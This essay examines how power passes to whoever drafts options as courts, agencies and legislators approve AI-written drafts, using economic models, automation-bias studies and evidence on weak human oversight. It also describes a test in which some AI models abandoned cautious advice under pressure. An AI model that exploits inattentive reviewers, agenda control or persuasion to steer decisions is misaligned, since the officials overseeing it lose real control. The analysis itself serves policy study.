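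The same secrecy covers a judge who changed her mind twice and rejected a colleague's advice, and a judge who pasted in an answer without reading it. The first should not have to defend her deliberations to the losing side. But a court cannot lift the secrecy for the second judge alone, because it would first have to examine how both judges reached their rulings to tell them apart.

AI use alone does not show whether a judge really decided a case. In Río Negro, the province whose AI protocol Chubut used as a model, the administrative courts prepared 3,461 of their 4,373 rulings with AI assistance in the first half of 2026, according to BarilocheOpina's *El 79% de las sentencias se elaboró con asistencia de IA* (2026). If courts treated AI assistance as a sign that the judge had not decided, about four in five of those rulings would be suspect.

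### Immunity for a judge accused of leaving everything to AI

T. Matthew Phillips, a California lawyer representing himself, sued Mari Parlade, the Nevada state judge handling his divorce. She had denied five of his motions together as frivolous because they lacked a required heading. Phillips replied that the heading was there but not in capital letters. According to Yona's *No Can Sue*, he concluded that software had rejected the motions and that Parlade had not checked the result. This inference is weak because a hurried human could make the same mistake. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada's *Order to Show Cause* (2025), a magistrate judge who recommended dismissing the case counted it as at least Phillips's tenth federal lawsuit connected with state court proceedings, none of them successful.

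Judges in the United States are immune from claims for damages over their judicial acts, even malicious ones, unless they clearly lacked jurisdiction. In a suit against a judge named Parlade, Phillips argued that a judge who relies "wholly on artificial intelligence" performs no judicial act. District Judge Gloria Navarro disagreed and dismissed the case on 12 August 2026. She considered the type of act rather than the thought behind it. Issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function, and the dispute concerned a case before Parlade, so the immunity applied even if Phillips's account was true.

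Navarro did not find that Parlade had used AI, and she did not rule on whether a judge may let AI make a decision. Berman notes in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies* that nothing in her decision supports the allegation. Granting immunity does not mean approving of what the judge did, because immunity also protects judges who act out of spite. It means the losing side has to appeal or seek a writ from a higher court instead of suing the judge.

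Navarro and the Australian judges in Pintarich's case were answering different questions, so their results are less opposed than they look. The Australian judges had to determine whether the tax office had bound itself, and they found that a letter without a mental process behind it was not a decision at all. Navarro had to determine whether a litigant could seek damages from a judge. A higher court could still overturn a ruling like Parlade's because of the heading. But if the litigant wanted to question her about how she had reached it, the principle that the Supreme Court applied in 1941 would be an obstacle.

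### Whether reviewing the reasons is enough

There is a good case for the Chubut high court's approach. A defendant needs a correct decision with reasons he can challenge. An appeal court could overturn the reasons in section IV if they were wrong, no matter who wrote them. If they were right, a new trial would put the victims and witnesses through the case again because of how the judge had prepared a document. Judges have also long had help with their writing. Law clerks draft opinions, and some American judges sign orders written by the winning side's lawyers. If courts allowed appeals about a judge's working methods, every losing party could try one, even if its only evidence was a heading in lower-case letters.

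This argument works best for questions of law, which appeal courts can usually decide afresh. Much of section IV dealt with such questions. The trial judge had to decide whether two problems made the evidence invalid: missing records of how police extracted the footage, and a five-day gap between the date set for the expert's examination and the date of the report. Another court can check his answers without knowing how he reached them.

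Appellate review is a weaker check on findings of fact. Appeal courts often defer to trial judges on whether a witness was truthful, because only the trial judge saw the witness. If the trial judge left that assessment to software that worked from a transcript, this reason for deferring no longer applies, but the written finding may look the same.

Written reasons have also become weaker evidence that someone thought about the case. When a person had to write them, ten coherent pages were a fair sign that someone, perhaps a clerk, had done so. A language model can produce ten such pages for either side in about a minute. Written reasons may still explain the result as well as before, but they show less about whether the judge considered the alternative.

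Stated reasons are also not always the real ones. In 2019 the US Supreme Court rejected the Trump administration's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census, because the evidence showed that officials had contrived it. Some of that evidence came from outside the official record, so a court that looked only at the stated explanation would not have seen it. Even in that case, the Supreme Court had blocked lawyers from questioning the commerce secretary under oath. Some decisions, such as most jury verdicts and many pardons, come without any reasons to review.

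Disclosure is a possible middle course. In October 2026 the highest court of La Pampa, another Argentine province, adopted a protocol that requires judges and officials to identify documents they prepare with AI assistance, according to El Diario de La Pampa's *El STJ puso límites al uso de inteligencia artificial* (2026). With such a label, the defence in Esquel would have known about the chatbot from the start. Zacchino's question would have remained open, because a judge could attach the same label whether AI polished her prose or decided the point. A log of what the judge asked, and when, would provide more information, but it would also expose part of the deliberation that the Chubut court wants to keep secret.

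## Why the power to decide can pass to whoever drafts the options

A judge can read every line of an AI draft, agree with it and sign it, and still have had little influence on the ruling, because she did not choose what the draft included or left out.

The problem is much older than AI. In *Bureaucracy*, the German sociologist Max Weber wrote that a political master always stands before the trained official "in the position of a dilettante facing the expert," whether the master is a king, an elected president, a parliament or a people voting in referendums. The text comes from *Economy and Society*, which his widow Marianne published in 1921/22, according to Sager and Rosser's *Weberian Bureaucracy* (2021). Frederick the Great of Prussia had about as much formal authority as anyone could, yet his decrees to abolish serfdom had little effect because his officials ignored them as the passing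 ideas of an amateur. Weber considered absolute monarchs weaker in this respect than constitutional ones, because an absolute monarch learned about his government only from his officials, while a constitutional king could also learn from public criticism of them.

In Weber's account, officials get this power from what they know and keep secret, which is why they resist parliaments that try to investigate for themselves. He did not think it came from being indispensable, because slaves were indispensable wherever they did most of the work and still had no power. His example poses a problem for the gradual disempowerment argument, which holds that a state's need for its people's work restrains how it treats them. That need restrains a ruler only if people can withhold their work.

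### Aghion and Tirole's model

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, built an economic model on Weber's observation. Applied to government, the model has a minister with the formal authority to choose one of several projects, or none, and an adviser who can propose one. At first neither can tell the projects apart, and because some would be disastrous, the minister will not pick one blindly.

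If the minister works on the file, she learns everything about the projects with probability E and nothing otherwise. The adviser likewise learns everything with probability e. When the minister is informed, she picks her best project, which is worth B to her. When only the adviser is informed, he proposes his own favourite, which gives her αB on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well their interests match. She approves his proposal because αB is better than nothing. If neither of them learns anything, no project goes ahead and she gets zero.

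Aghion and Tirole let the cost of the minister's effort rise ever more steeply. With the simple cost cE²/2, her expected payoff is

EB + (1 − E)eαB − cE²/2.

A little more effort gains her B(1 − αe), the difference between her best project and what she can expect if she leaves the matter to the adviser. It costs her cE. Her best effort is where the two are equal:

E = B(1 − αe)/c.

Suppose B and c both equal 1. A mediocre adviser is informed half the time (e = 0.5) and proposes projects worth 60 percent as much to the minister as her best one (α = 0.6). The minister then sets her effort, E, at 0.70. The adviser in effect decides when he is informed and she is not, which happens in 15 percent of cases (0.30 × 0.5). If an excellent adviser replaces him, with e = 0.95 and α = 0.9, the minister's effort drops to 0.145 and the new adviser in effect decides about 81 percent of cases, although her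 legal powers have not changed.

She is also better off. After accounting for her effort, her payoff is 0.50 with no adviser, 0.55 with the mediocre one and 0.87 with the excellent one. A minister who approves four out of five proposals without examining them may therefore be using her time well.

The adviser can gain real authority without getting better at the job. If the minister has to split her limited energy among three equally important files, her effort on each falls to a third of what it was, and even the mediocre adviser decides 38 percent of cases instead of 15. Urgency has the same effect, because a minister with less time to investigate is more likely to approve the proposal she has been given. Aghion and Tirole add that an adviser with a self-serving proposal might therefore submit it late, although the delay could make the minister suspicious.

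In their model, officials also have a motive for the secrecy that Weber described. An adviser who is usually well informed, and who would gain little from the minister's preferred project, does better by withholding material that would make his work easier to check.

Aghion and Tirole do see a benefit in the minister's loss of control. A subordinate has less reason to look for good projects if his superior keeps overruling him, so the superior can gain by interfering less. This is a weak reason for leaving an AI system alone, because rejecting its drafts does not make it put less effort into later ones. AI can also make checking easier. If a tool that explains the file halves c, the minister doubles her effort with the excellent adviser to 0.29, and the adviser's share of decisions falls from 81 to 67 percent.

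### When the trust is misplaced

So far the minister has judged α correctly. Suppose she believes it is 0.9 when it is really 0.6, and the adviser is informed 95 percent of the time. She still sets her effort at 0.145 and expects a payoff of 0.87, but she gets 0.62. Had she known the truth, she would have set her effort at 0.43 and got 0.66, so the misjudgment lowers her payoff by only 0.04.

But her loss grows with the square of the error. If the true α is 0.2, she gets 0.30 when she could have had 0.52. With these numbers, her misplaced trust leaves her worse off than having no adviser if the true α is below about 0.45.

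A minister who kept count of her disagreements with her adviser would probably notice how far his preferences differed from hers, as long as the files she examined were typical of the ones she didn't. Out of 200 decisions, she fully understands about 29, and the adviser has a proposal in 27 or 28 of those. In one version of the model, α is the chance that both prefer the same project, so she would disagree with him about three times if α were 0.9 and about 11 times if it were 0.6. However, an adviser who can guess which files she will examine can propose what she would want in those.

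The minister in the model also bears the full consequences of a bad choice, whereas when an official approves a benefit refusal, the claimant bears most of them. If the official gives the stakes only a fifth of their true weight, her effort with the excellent adviser falls from 0.145 to 0.029, and the adviser decides 92 percent of cases. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) formalises a similar problem. A person who keeps the final decision may accept an AI's advice even when her own answer would be more accurate, because working it out takes effort. Higher stakes reduce the problem but remove it only if thinking takes no effort. Dell'Acqua concludes in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that a better algorithm can produce worse results overall if the people using it stop paying attention.

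Aghion and Tirole take α as given, though they mention that a superior can raise it through recruitment, training and rules. A ministry that rents an AI system has less control over α because the vendor trained the system. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, tested how much this matters for companies by giving AI models 20 business dilemmas, each with two defensible options. In one, contamination in a food plant is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can keep producing and monitor it or halt production to find the source. Park then added a sentence of pressure, for example that the company would go bankrupt within months without savings, and recorded whether the recommendation changed.

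A small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 without the later training that shapes a model's values and manners switched away from the more cautious or principled option in 20 of 30 cases. With that training, it switched in 5 of 57. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini switched in 15 of 60 cases and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 in 1 of 60. These two models differed most on harm to third parties, where GPT-5 mini switched in 7 of 9 cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 1.

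The tests used small models and blunt prompts, and stubbornness is not necessarily a fault, since many people would want a food company's adviser to hold firm on contamination. But the results suggest that a manager's α depends partly on the vendor the company chose and the subject. A manager who has found the system reliable on one kind of question could easily overestimate it on another.

### Romer and Rosenthal's model

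Aghion and Tirole's adviser gets his way because the minister doesn't know enough. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) showed that a drafter can also get his way against people who know exactly what they want and what is on offer.

In a local referendum on public spending, a school superintendent might propose a budget that residents can only accept or reject. If they reject it, the law sets a fallback, such as last year's budget or no budget at all. The superintendent is the agenda-setter, the person who chooses which options reach the people who decide. In this example, he wants as large a budget as possible, perhaps because he believes in education.

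A voter might have an ideal budget of 50 and dislike a budget more the further it is from 50, in either direction. If the fall-back is 20, she will accept anything up to 80, which is as far from 50 as 20 is. So the setter offers 80 and it passes (Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter votes yes). If the fall-back is 45, the most he can get is 55. In both cases the voter would have preferred 50, but the setter didn't offer it. If the fall-back is 50 or more, he can't get more than the fall-back.

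The setter's power therefore depends on how bad the fall-back is. Romer and Rosenthal applied this to Oregon, where school districts could spend up to a limit, based on their 1916 spending, without asking the voters. They predicted that, other things being equal, districts with low limits would end up with larger budgets, because voters there faced a worse fall-back. In 1978 they were still developing a test of this prediction.

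They also warned against a reform then before the US Congress, which would have made agencies justify the budgets of federal programmes from zero every five years. The reform was meant to cut waste, but if most legislators wanted to keep a programme, the threat of losing all its funding could help the agency get more money, unless legislators had time to review the budget carefully.

Human-only rules can have the same side effect. If a benefits agency cannot decide a claim until an official approves the draft, rejecting the draft keeps the claimant waiting. A judge who rejects a draft usually has to write the ruling herself. With two hours and 40 minutes per case, as in Shenzhen, she has little time to do so and may sign a draft she considers mediocre.

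The fall-back can also get worse over time. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) points out that an administration that has replaced its own experts with AI cannot easily take the work back. In Romer and Rosenthal's terms, an agency that still employs good drafters might have a fall-back of 45. If it lets them go and the fall-back drops to 20, the highest AI proposal it would accept rises from 55 to 80, even though the rule about who decides has not changed.

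The drafter's power matters little if the drafter and the decider want the same thing. If the decider's ideal is 50, a drafter who also wants 50 will offer 50 whatever the fall-back. A drafter who wants 60 will offer 60 when the fall-back is 20, and 55 when it is 45. An AI system can cause the same problem without wanting anything, if its drafts consistently lean one way or reflect the wishes of whoever writes its templates.

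*A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, also from 1978, suggested that the effect extends beyond take-it-or-leave-it votes. It reported that someone could apparently control a group's decision in some circumstances by controlling only its agenda, though nobody yet knew how broad those circumstances were.

### Amendments and rival drafters

Real deciders can often do more than vote yes or no. If the voter in the example can amend the proposal, she changes 80 to 50, which removes the setter's advantage. Judges can likewise rewrite any line of a draft.

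But amending takes effort. Suppose the voter minds that effort as much as having a budget 10 away from her ideal. The setter can then offer 60 and she will leave it alone. The power to amend still gets her a budget 20 closer to her ideal than the original offer of 80, but the setter can exceed her ideal by any amount too small to be worth correcting. She also has to know that a better option exists, which is Aghion and Tirole's problem again. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) makes the same point about laboratories, where whoever controls which hypotheses and evidence people see can shape their decision even without the right to approve it.

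A rival drafter can supply the missing option. Suppose a second drafter wants to spend as little as possible. If the first offers 80, the second can win with 21, which is slightly closer to the voter's preferred 50. The first can reply with 78, and they continue until both offer 50. The voter only has to choose between them. Weber described rulers who did something similar by surrounding themselves with councils of experts and using one expert to check another.

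This works because the two drafters want opposite things. If both want as large a budget as possible and care only about the result, neither has a reason to undercut the other. Both offer 80, and the voter may take their agreement as a sign that 80 is right. Two drafters with the same aim compete only if each gains something from having the voter pick its proposal.

Two drafting tools built on the same AI model could easily favor the same options. The closest evidence comes from forecasting. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), researchers had ten agents built on the same model answer 50 questions, and found that the group was equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. It was right 67.6 percent of the time, no better than a single agent, which was right 70.2 percent of the time. Buying the second tool from another vendor may not help much.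 *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Some of the answers may have been in the models' training data, which complicates the comparison.

Models can also fail on the same questions because those questions are hard, and human experts presumably miss many of them too. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that conclusions about whether models agree too much can change drastically with the assumptions about difficulty and the set of models compared. A shared error about the future also differs from a shared preference for longer prison sentences or larger budgets, so these studies only give a reason to test two drafters for independence before relying on them.

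Instructions can make copies of one model disagree. When the prediction-market researchers told some agents to bet against the truth, those agents' errors were negatively correlated with the honest agents' errors (−0.33). A minister could similarly have one copy argue for a proposal and another against it. Park cites earlier economic work on advocates, who present information selectively but check each other because the losing side can appeal. The minister would hear objections that a single drafter might have left out, but she still wouldn't learn of options that neither copy had thought of.

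Romer and Rosenthal left open whether competition for the setter's position would lead to the budget that the middle voter wants, or some of the monopoly power would survive.

### Advisers who change what the decider wants

In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the voter's ideal is fixed at 50, and the setter knows it. There is only one vote, so the voter cannot reject 80 this year in the hope of a better offer next year. Aghion and Tirole's minister likewise knows from the start what she wants and lacks only information about the projects.

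An adviser who talks to the voter every day may change what she wants. If the setter persuades her that the ideal budget is 60 instead of 50, then with a fall-back of 20 he can get 100 instead of 80. Each unit he adds to her ideal gains him two. Neither the power to amend nor competition between drafters would protect her original aim, because she would now change 100 to 60, and rival drafters would compete to offer her 60.

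In Aghion and Tirole's model, a minister who comes to share her adviser's preferences would appear better off. The model measures how closely their preferences match with α. As α rises towards 1, she checks less, the adviser decides more, and her measured payoff goes up.

Good advisers change people's minds too, which is part of why a minister needs them. She may want a larger school budget because she has learned that the roofs leak, or because her adviser showed her only the schools with leaking roofs. Her new ideal is 60 in both cases, and neither model distinguishes between them. The difference matters more as people ask AI what to want as well as how to get it, and chatbots can already shift voters' opinions.

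## What people do when asked to approve a machine's recommendation

In Aghion and Tirole's model, an official with little time and little at stake approves most of what reaches her. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment offices used a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help each person could apply for. Counsellors had the final say, but they changed the computed profile in only 0.58 percent of cases, according to early ministry figures that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*.

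### Poland's profiles for the unemployed

The program scored the answers to 24 questions. Eight answers, such as age and education, came from existing records, and a counsellor entered the other 16 during an interview. A secret formula then added up the points and compared the result with fixed cut-offs. People in the second profile could apply for the widest range of help. Those in the third profile, about one in three unemployed people, could get almost none and had no right of appeal.

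Counsellors could accept the profile without explanation, but to change it they had to type a justification, which the ministry could inspect. The screen also displayed a warning that the system registered every change. Counsellors had little time, too. In 2014 each had an average of 234 unemployed people to look after, and that December the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to answer.

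Almost half of the counsellors (49.3 percent) changed a profile at least once, so they knew they could. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, give a later figure of "below 4 per cent" for corrections, which is higher but still low. In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (2022), Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that staff were critical of the program but reluctant to overrule it openly, and that some worked around it instead.

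The form, for example, had no option for homelessness as an obstacle to finding work. Some counsellors ticked the nearest answer, such as "too much competition", and others made sure homeless people ended up in the third profile whatever their score. These choices didn't necessarily count as overrides, so the override rate of 0.58 percent understates the counsellors' influence. But counsellors exercised much of that influence without giving reasons, and unemployed people couldn't see which answers the counsellors had ticked.

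It is also unclear how many profiles the counsellors should have changed, because the ministry had never estimated anyone's chances of finding a job. It had adjusted the formula to put 60 percent of people in the second profile and 20 percent in each of the others, and later changed those targets to 70 and 15 percent. The government withdrew the program in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal held that the rules on personal data belonged in a statute, not a ministerial regulation.

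### Cigna's batch denials

The Polish counsellors met the people they were classifying, but doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, refused claims without opening the patient's file, according to a March 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

Cigna had a list of the diagnoses for which it would pay for each test or procedure. If a claim's diagnosis didn't match the list, the software marked the claim for refusal, and a doctor signed the refusals in batches. In two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor refused 121,000 claims, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average speed.

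These figures come from internal spreadsheets and former employees. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system speeds up payment for routine screenings and never stops a patient from getting care, because the review happens afterwards. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the figures.

Nobody can review a medical claim in 1.2 seconds, so if the spreadsheets are right, the doctors signed the refusals without reviewing the claims. The refusals could still have been correct, since a simple list could be right about most routine tests. But the list was wrong about a $350 blood test that had confirmed a patient's vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld that refusal because the patient had no previous record of a deficiency, and an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. Such corrections were probably rare whatever the error rate,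 because Cigna expected only 5 percent of people to appeal.

The doctors' inattention was by design. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said that having doctors review each refusal would be an "administrative hassle" and require many more doctors. Cigna's doctors also had little time for the cases they did review individually. The company's dashboards for early 2022 listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve an expensive treatment in advance, according to a later ProPublica article that PNHP, a doctors' campaign group, republished.

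### Bail judges who overrule the algorithm

American bail judges, who decide whether defendants go free before trial, overrule machines far more often. New York City's assessment tool recommended unconditional release for nearly 80 percent of people charged with felonies between 2021 and 2023. Judges followed that advice about half the time in nonviolent cases and less than a third of the time in violent ones, according to Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds* (2025). Hell Gate reports that they overruled the tool more often when defendants were Black or Hispanic.

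In another large city, in the mid-Atlantic, judges overrode 12 percent of recommendations to release and 54 percent of recommendations to detain, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). A fear of releasing someone who then commits a crime doesn't explain this pattern, though it might explain the one in New York.

A tool may still influence judges who often overrule it. Kentucky's judges already knew each defendant's predicted risk when, in June 2011, the state added a recommendation against cash bail in lower-risk cases. Albright found in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that the recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30 to 40 percent. One explanation is that a judge who follows official advice can point to it if the defendant reoffends. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent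 Preferences* models a similar effect, in which the recommended action becomes a default that decision-makers are reluctant to reject. But in the first randomised trial of a pretrial risk score, showing the score to a judge had little overall effect on the decisions.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, asked whether the overrides in the mid-Atlantic city made decisions more accurate. Accuracy is hard to measure because nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have missed court or committed a crime if released. But the city assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the economists could use the more lenient judges' results to estimate what would have happened to defendants whom stricter judges detained. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so a judge would do worse than the algorithm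 only by picking the wrong people to release, not simply by being more lenient.

On average the judges did worse than the algorithm. The rate of missed court dates and new arrests was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges, an increase of about 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges underperformed the algorithm, while the other 10 percent beat it. Nearly 70 percent of all judges made overrides that were no better than random.

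The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for similar-looking defendants. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and ability to pay, while the worse ones put more on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also overreacted to unrelated events. After they heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for other people fell by up to about 12 percentage points.

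These estimates depend on extrapolating from lenient judges to strict ones, although several methods gave similar results. They also assume that the judge's whole task is to predict misconduct. That is reasonable for bail, where the law allows judges to consider little else, but less so for sentencing or custody disputes, where people disagree about the aim as well as the facts.

### Experiments, from cockpits to language models

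Field studies rarely reveal which recommendations were wrong, but experimenters can plant the errors themselves. In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem, students using it noticed the problem 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without an aid. Some also followed the aid's incorrect instructions even though reliable instruments contradicted them.

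Later research showed that automation bias is only part of the problem. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) summarises a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than 100 experiments, which found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced accuracy when the AI was better than the person and improved it when it wasn't. People also ignore good advice, and explanations don't reliably help them tell good advice from bad. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct.

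That finding matters more for language models, which can produce a fluent explanation for almost any answer. In 2025 Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73.3 percent, while those who got only correct advice scored 84.9 percent. Since the advice was wrong on only half of the cases, the gap on those cases was presumably about twice as large. But both groups had AI advice, so the trial doesn't show whether wrong advice is worse than none.

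In another 2025 trial, by Selin Everett and colleagues, American clinicians who used conventional reference materials scored about 75 percent on diagnostic cases. Those who made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's diagnosis scored 82 percent, and those who saw the AI's diagnosis first scored 85 percent. The AI alone scored about 90 percent. The order made little difference, so the trial only weakly supports having judges decide before they see a draft, at least if the aim is accuracy.

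The two trials complicate the older picture by showing that professionals can do better with a language model than without one and still be less accurate than the model alone. Better models now exist than those used in either trial. A better model makes fewer errors, but its reviewer also has less reason to expect them, so she may miss a larger share of those that remain.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

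In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), written before language models were in wide use, the policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that relied on human oversight. The policies depend on people to spot an algorithm's mistakes and correct them, and Green argued from the evidence that people mostly can't do this.

If Green is right, the policies fail to protect people and also make flawed algorithms easier to adopt. A government that would hesitate to let a flawed algorithm refuse benefits can adopt it once an official has to approve each refusal. The requirement reassures the public and lets the agency blame the official when something goes wrong. In a passage that Wilson and colleagues quote, Green calls this a loophole that lets agencies "shirk accountability for any harms that result." He wanted agencies to show that their oversight works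 before they rely on it.

Whether an oversight rule does harm in this way depends on what the agency would do without it. If the agency would use the algorithm anyway, even a reviewer who catches one error in twenty helps, as long as she doesn't add more errors than she removes. But if the legislature allowed the algorithm because of the reviewer, the same reviewer may leave claimants worse off. Cigna's case fits neither description well, because its doctors' signatures helped it meet a legal requirement, but the company also saved money by having them do so little.

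The bail study partly answers Green, because one judge in ten added something the algorithm lacked. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single oversight policy suits every reviewer. They also cite research in which doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they knew more. But in another study they cite, hiring managers who frequently overruled a test made worse hires.

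Giving discretion only to the better judges would be hard in practice. The better bail judges had about the same experience, politics and demographics as the worse ones, although they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. A court would first have to measure judges' results, and a defendant can't choose among them. Green's argument is also mainly about whether oversight prevents errors. A legislature might still accept slightly less accurate decisions so that a named judge can answer for them, but it should then defend the rule on grounds of accountability rather than as a check on the machine.

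### How to read an override rate

The override rate, the share of recommendations that a reviewer changes, is poor evidence of whether review is real, though officials and journalists often cite it. The bail judges who improved on the algorithm and those who did worse changed its recommendations about equally often. A low rate can result from either a good machine or an inattentive reviewer.

Suppose four agencies each handle 1,000 recommendations, and changing a wrong one always makes it right:

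| Agency | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones caught | Correct ones changed | Override rate | Catch rate | Errors after review |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A: good machine, careful reviewer | 20 | 18 | 2 | 2% | 90% | 4 |
| B: poor machine, inattentive reviewer | 200 | 10 | 10 | 2% | 5% | 200 |
| C: poor machine, careful reviewer | 200 | 180 | 20 | 20% | 90% | 40 |
| D: good machine, erratic reviewer | 20 | 10 | 190 | 20% | 50% | 200 |

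Agencies A and B have the same override rate, but B makes 50 times as many errors, and its reviewer has not reduced them. A legislature that required every agency to override at least 10 percent of recommendations would approve of D, whose reviewer increased errors from 20 to 200, and punish A.

The catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer corrects, distinguishes A from B. But a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error, so an agency also needs to know how many correct recommendations the reviewer changes. This second measure identifies D.

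To calculate either figure, someone has to know which recommendations were wrong. An agency can insert test cases with known answers among the real ones, but reviewers who spot the tests may be careful only with those, and planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. Even this would have been difficult in Poland, because the ministry had decided what share of people should get each profile but not what would make a particular person's profile wrong.

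## Legislators: what bills written by staff and lobbyists show about AI drafting

Members of the US Congress almost never write the laws they vote on. *The Origins of Legislation* (Sitaraman, 2015) describes how Henry Clay drafted a proposal for the Compromise of 1850 by hand, but a senator today leaves that work to staff, who share it with professional drafters, government agencies and lobbyists. Legislators were approving drafts written by other people long before judges began to sign drafts written by AI, and their record helps to show when someone can control a decision without writing it.

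### From request to vote

For *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside* (2013), Gluck and Bressman interviewed 137 congressional staff members from both parties and both chambers who worked on drafting. Sitaraman drew partly on his own time as senior counsel to Senator Elizabeth Warren. In both accounts, the elected member sets a direction and other people choose the words.

Suppose a senator wants airlines to compensate passengers for long delays. She tells a legislative assistant, who may call consumer groups, academics and the airlines before writing a page of bullet points. The Office of the Legislative Counsel, a nonpartisan team of professional drafters, typically turns the bullet points into statutory language. Staff brought up this office's role more than 60 times in Gluck and Bressman's interviews without being asked. Lawyers at the Department of Transportation may also help, although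 their department would later carry out the law. Walker (2017) sees an advantage in having one office at an agency work on both bills and regulations, because its lawyers can use what the agency has learned from applying earlier laws.

The bill then goes to a committee, whose staff rework it and write a report explaining it. They work for the chair or the senior minority member, so any other senator has to negotiate with people she can't fire.

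Few members read the text of the bills they vote on. The Senate Finance Committee and the House Budget Committee vote on a plain-language description, never on the text. When a bill reaches the floor, party staff supply short summaries. Sitaraman writes that a summary may be all a member reads before voting if her own staff haven't briefed her. "The very best members don't even read the text," one staffer told Gluck and Bressman. Staff also edit laws after they pass. According to *The Congressional Bureaucracy*, the Office of the Law Revision Counsel reorders their sections and cleans up their language when it fits them into the US Code.

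In other cases the senator's office doesn't even write the bullet points. Sometimes an agency and an industry agree on a text and hand it to Congress to pass quickly. According to figures Sitaraman cites, congressional staff estimated that 25 percent of first drafts come from the White House and agencies and 34 percent from outside groups and policy experts, or about three in five in total. These percentages are staff members' impressions, though, and a first draft may differ greatly from the final law.

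Nourse and Schacter had earlier interviewed staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee and also found that staffers, lobbyists and professional drafters wrote the laws. This has advantages. Shobe (2014) argues that Congress used to lack the resources to draft well, but over forty years built up the researchers and professional drafters who now do so.

Gluck and Bressman's interviewees denied that any of this put them in charge. One explained that "staff don't keep their jobs if they disagree with members." Staff have a reason to describe themselves as loyal, but members can indeed dismiss them, and a member who hires people who share her views can safely leave more to them. Hiring and firing give members less control over the wording. In *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, the second part of the study, Bressman and Gluck stress how much of the text comes from nonpartisan professionals.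 Members can't replace these drafters over their politics, but the drafters also have no policy of their own to promote.

### Model bills and a bank's draft

Lobbyists have a policy to promote. In 2019 *USA Today*, the *Arizona Republic* and the Center for Public Integrity published "Copy, Paste, Legislate", a two-year investigation of model bills, the ready-made texts that companies, industry groups and think tanks offer to legislators. The two newspapers used an algorithm to compare known model bills with nearly one million bills from all 50 states and Congress. They found that legislators introduced at least 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from models over eight years, and that more than 2,100 of them became law.

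That is only about one bill in a hundred. But the algorithm looked for nearly identical wording, so it missed bills that rephrased an idea from a model bill, as well as copies of model bills that the reporters didn't have. It also couldn't measure whether the copied bills did harm. Some made it harder to sue companies, and others helped members of the military vote.

Legislators often didn't know what they were sponsoring. Thomas Murt, a Pennsylvania Republican, had sponsored 72 of the copied bills, more than any other state legislator in the country, and 13 of them became law. He was the main sponsor of only one and had signed on to the rest after reading short memos that contained neither the bills' text nor their writers' names. After reporters explained the bills to him, he said he would reconsider his support for two of them, including one that shielded a company from asbestos claims.

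The reporters also interviewed more than 50 sponsors. Half said they knew their bill came from model legislation. Another 20 didn't know the source or claimed to have written at least part of the bill, and five insisted it was their own work even though whole passages matched the model legislation. Almost all either defended copying or had no opinion on it.

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) is a business-backed group that supplies conservative model bills. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, a political scientist who has studied ALEC, told the reporters that less experienced legislators were more likely to copy model bills. He said these legislators know they are conservative and favour business but don't know how to turn that into bills. His 2014 study of ALEC's bills similarly found that the group had most influence where legislators had the least time and staff to develop policy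 themselves. He thought ALEC's conferences mattered as well as its model bills, because new members formed lasting relationships there.

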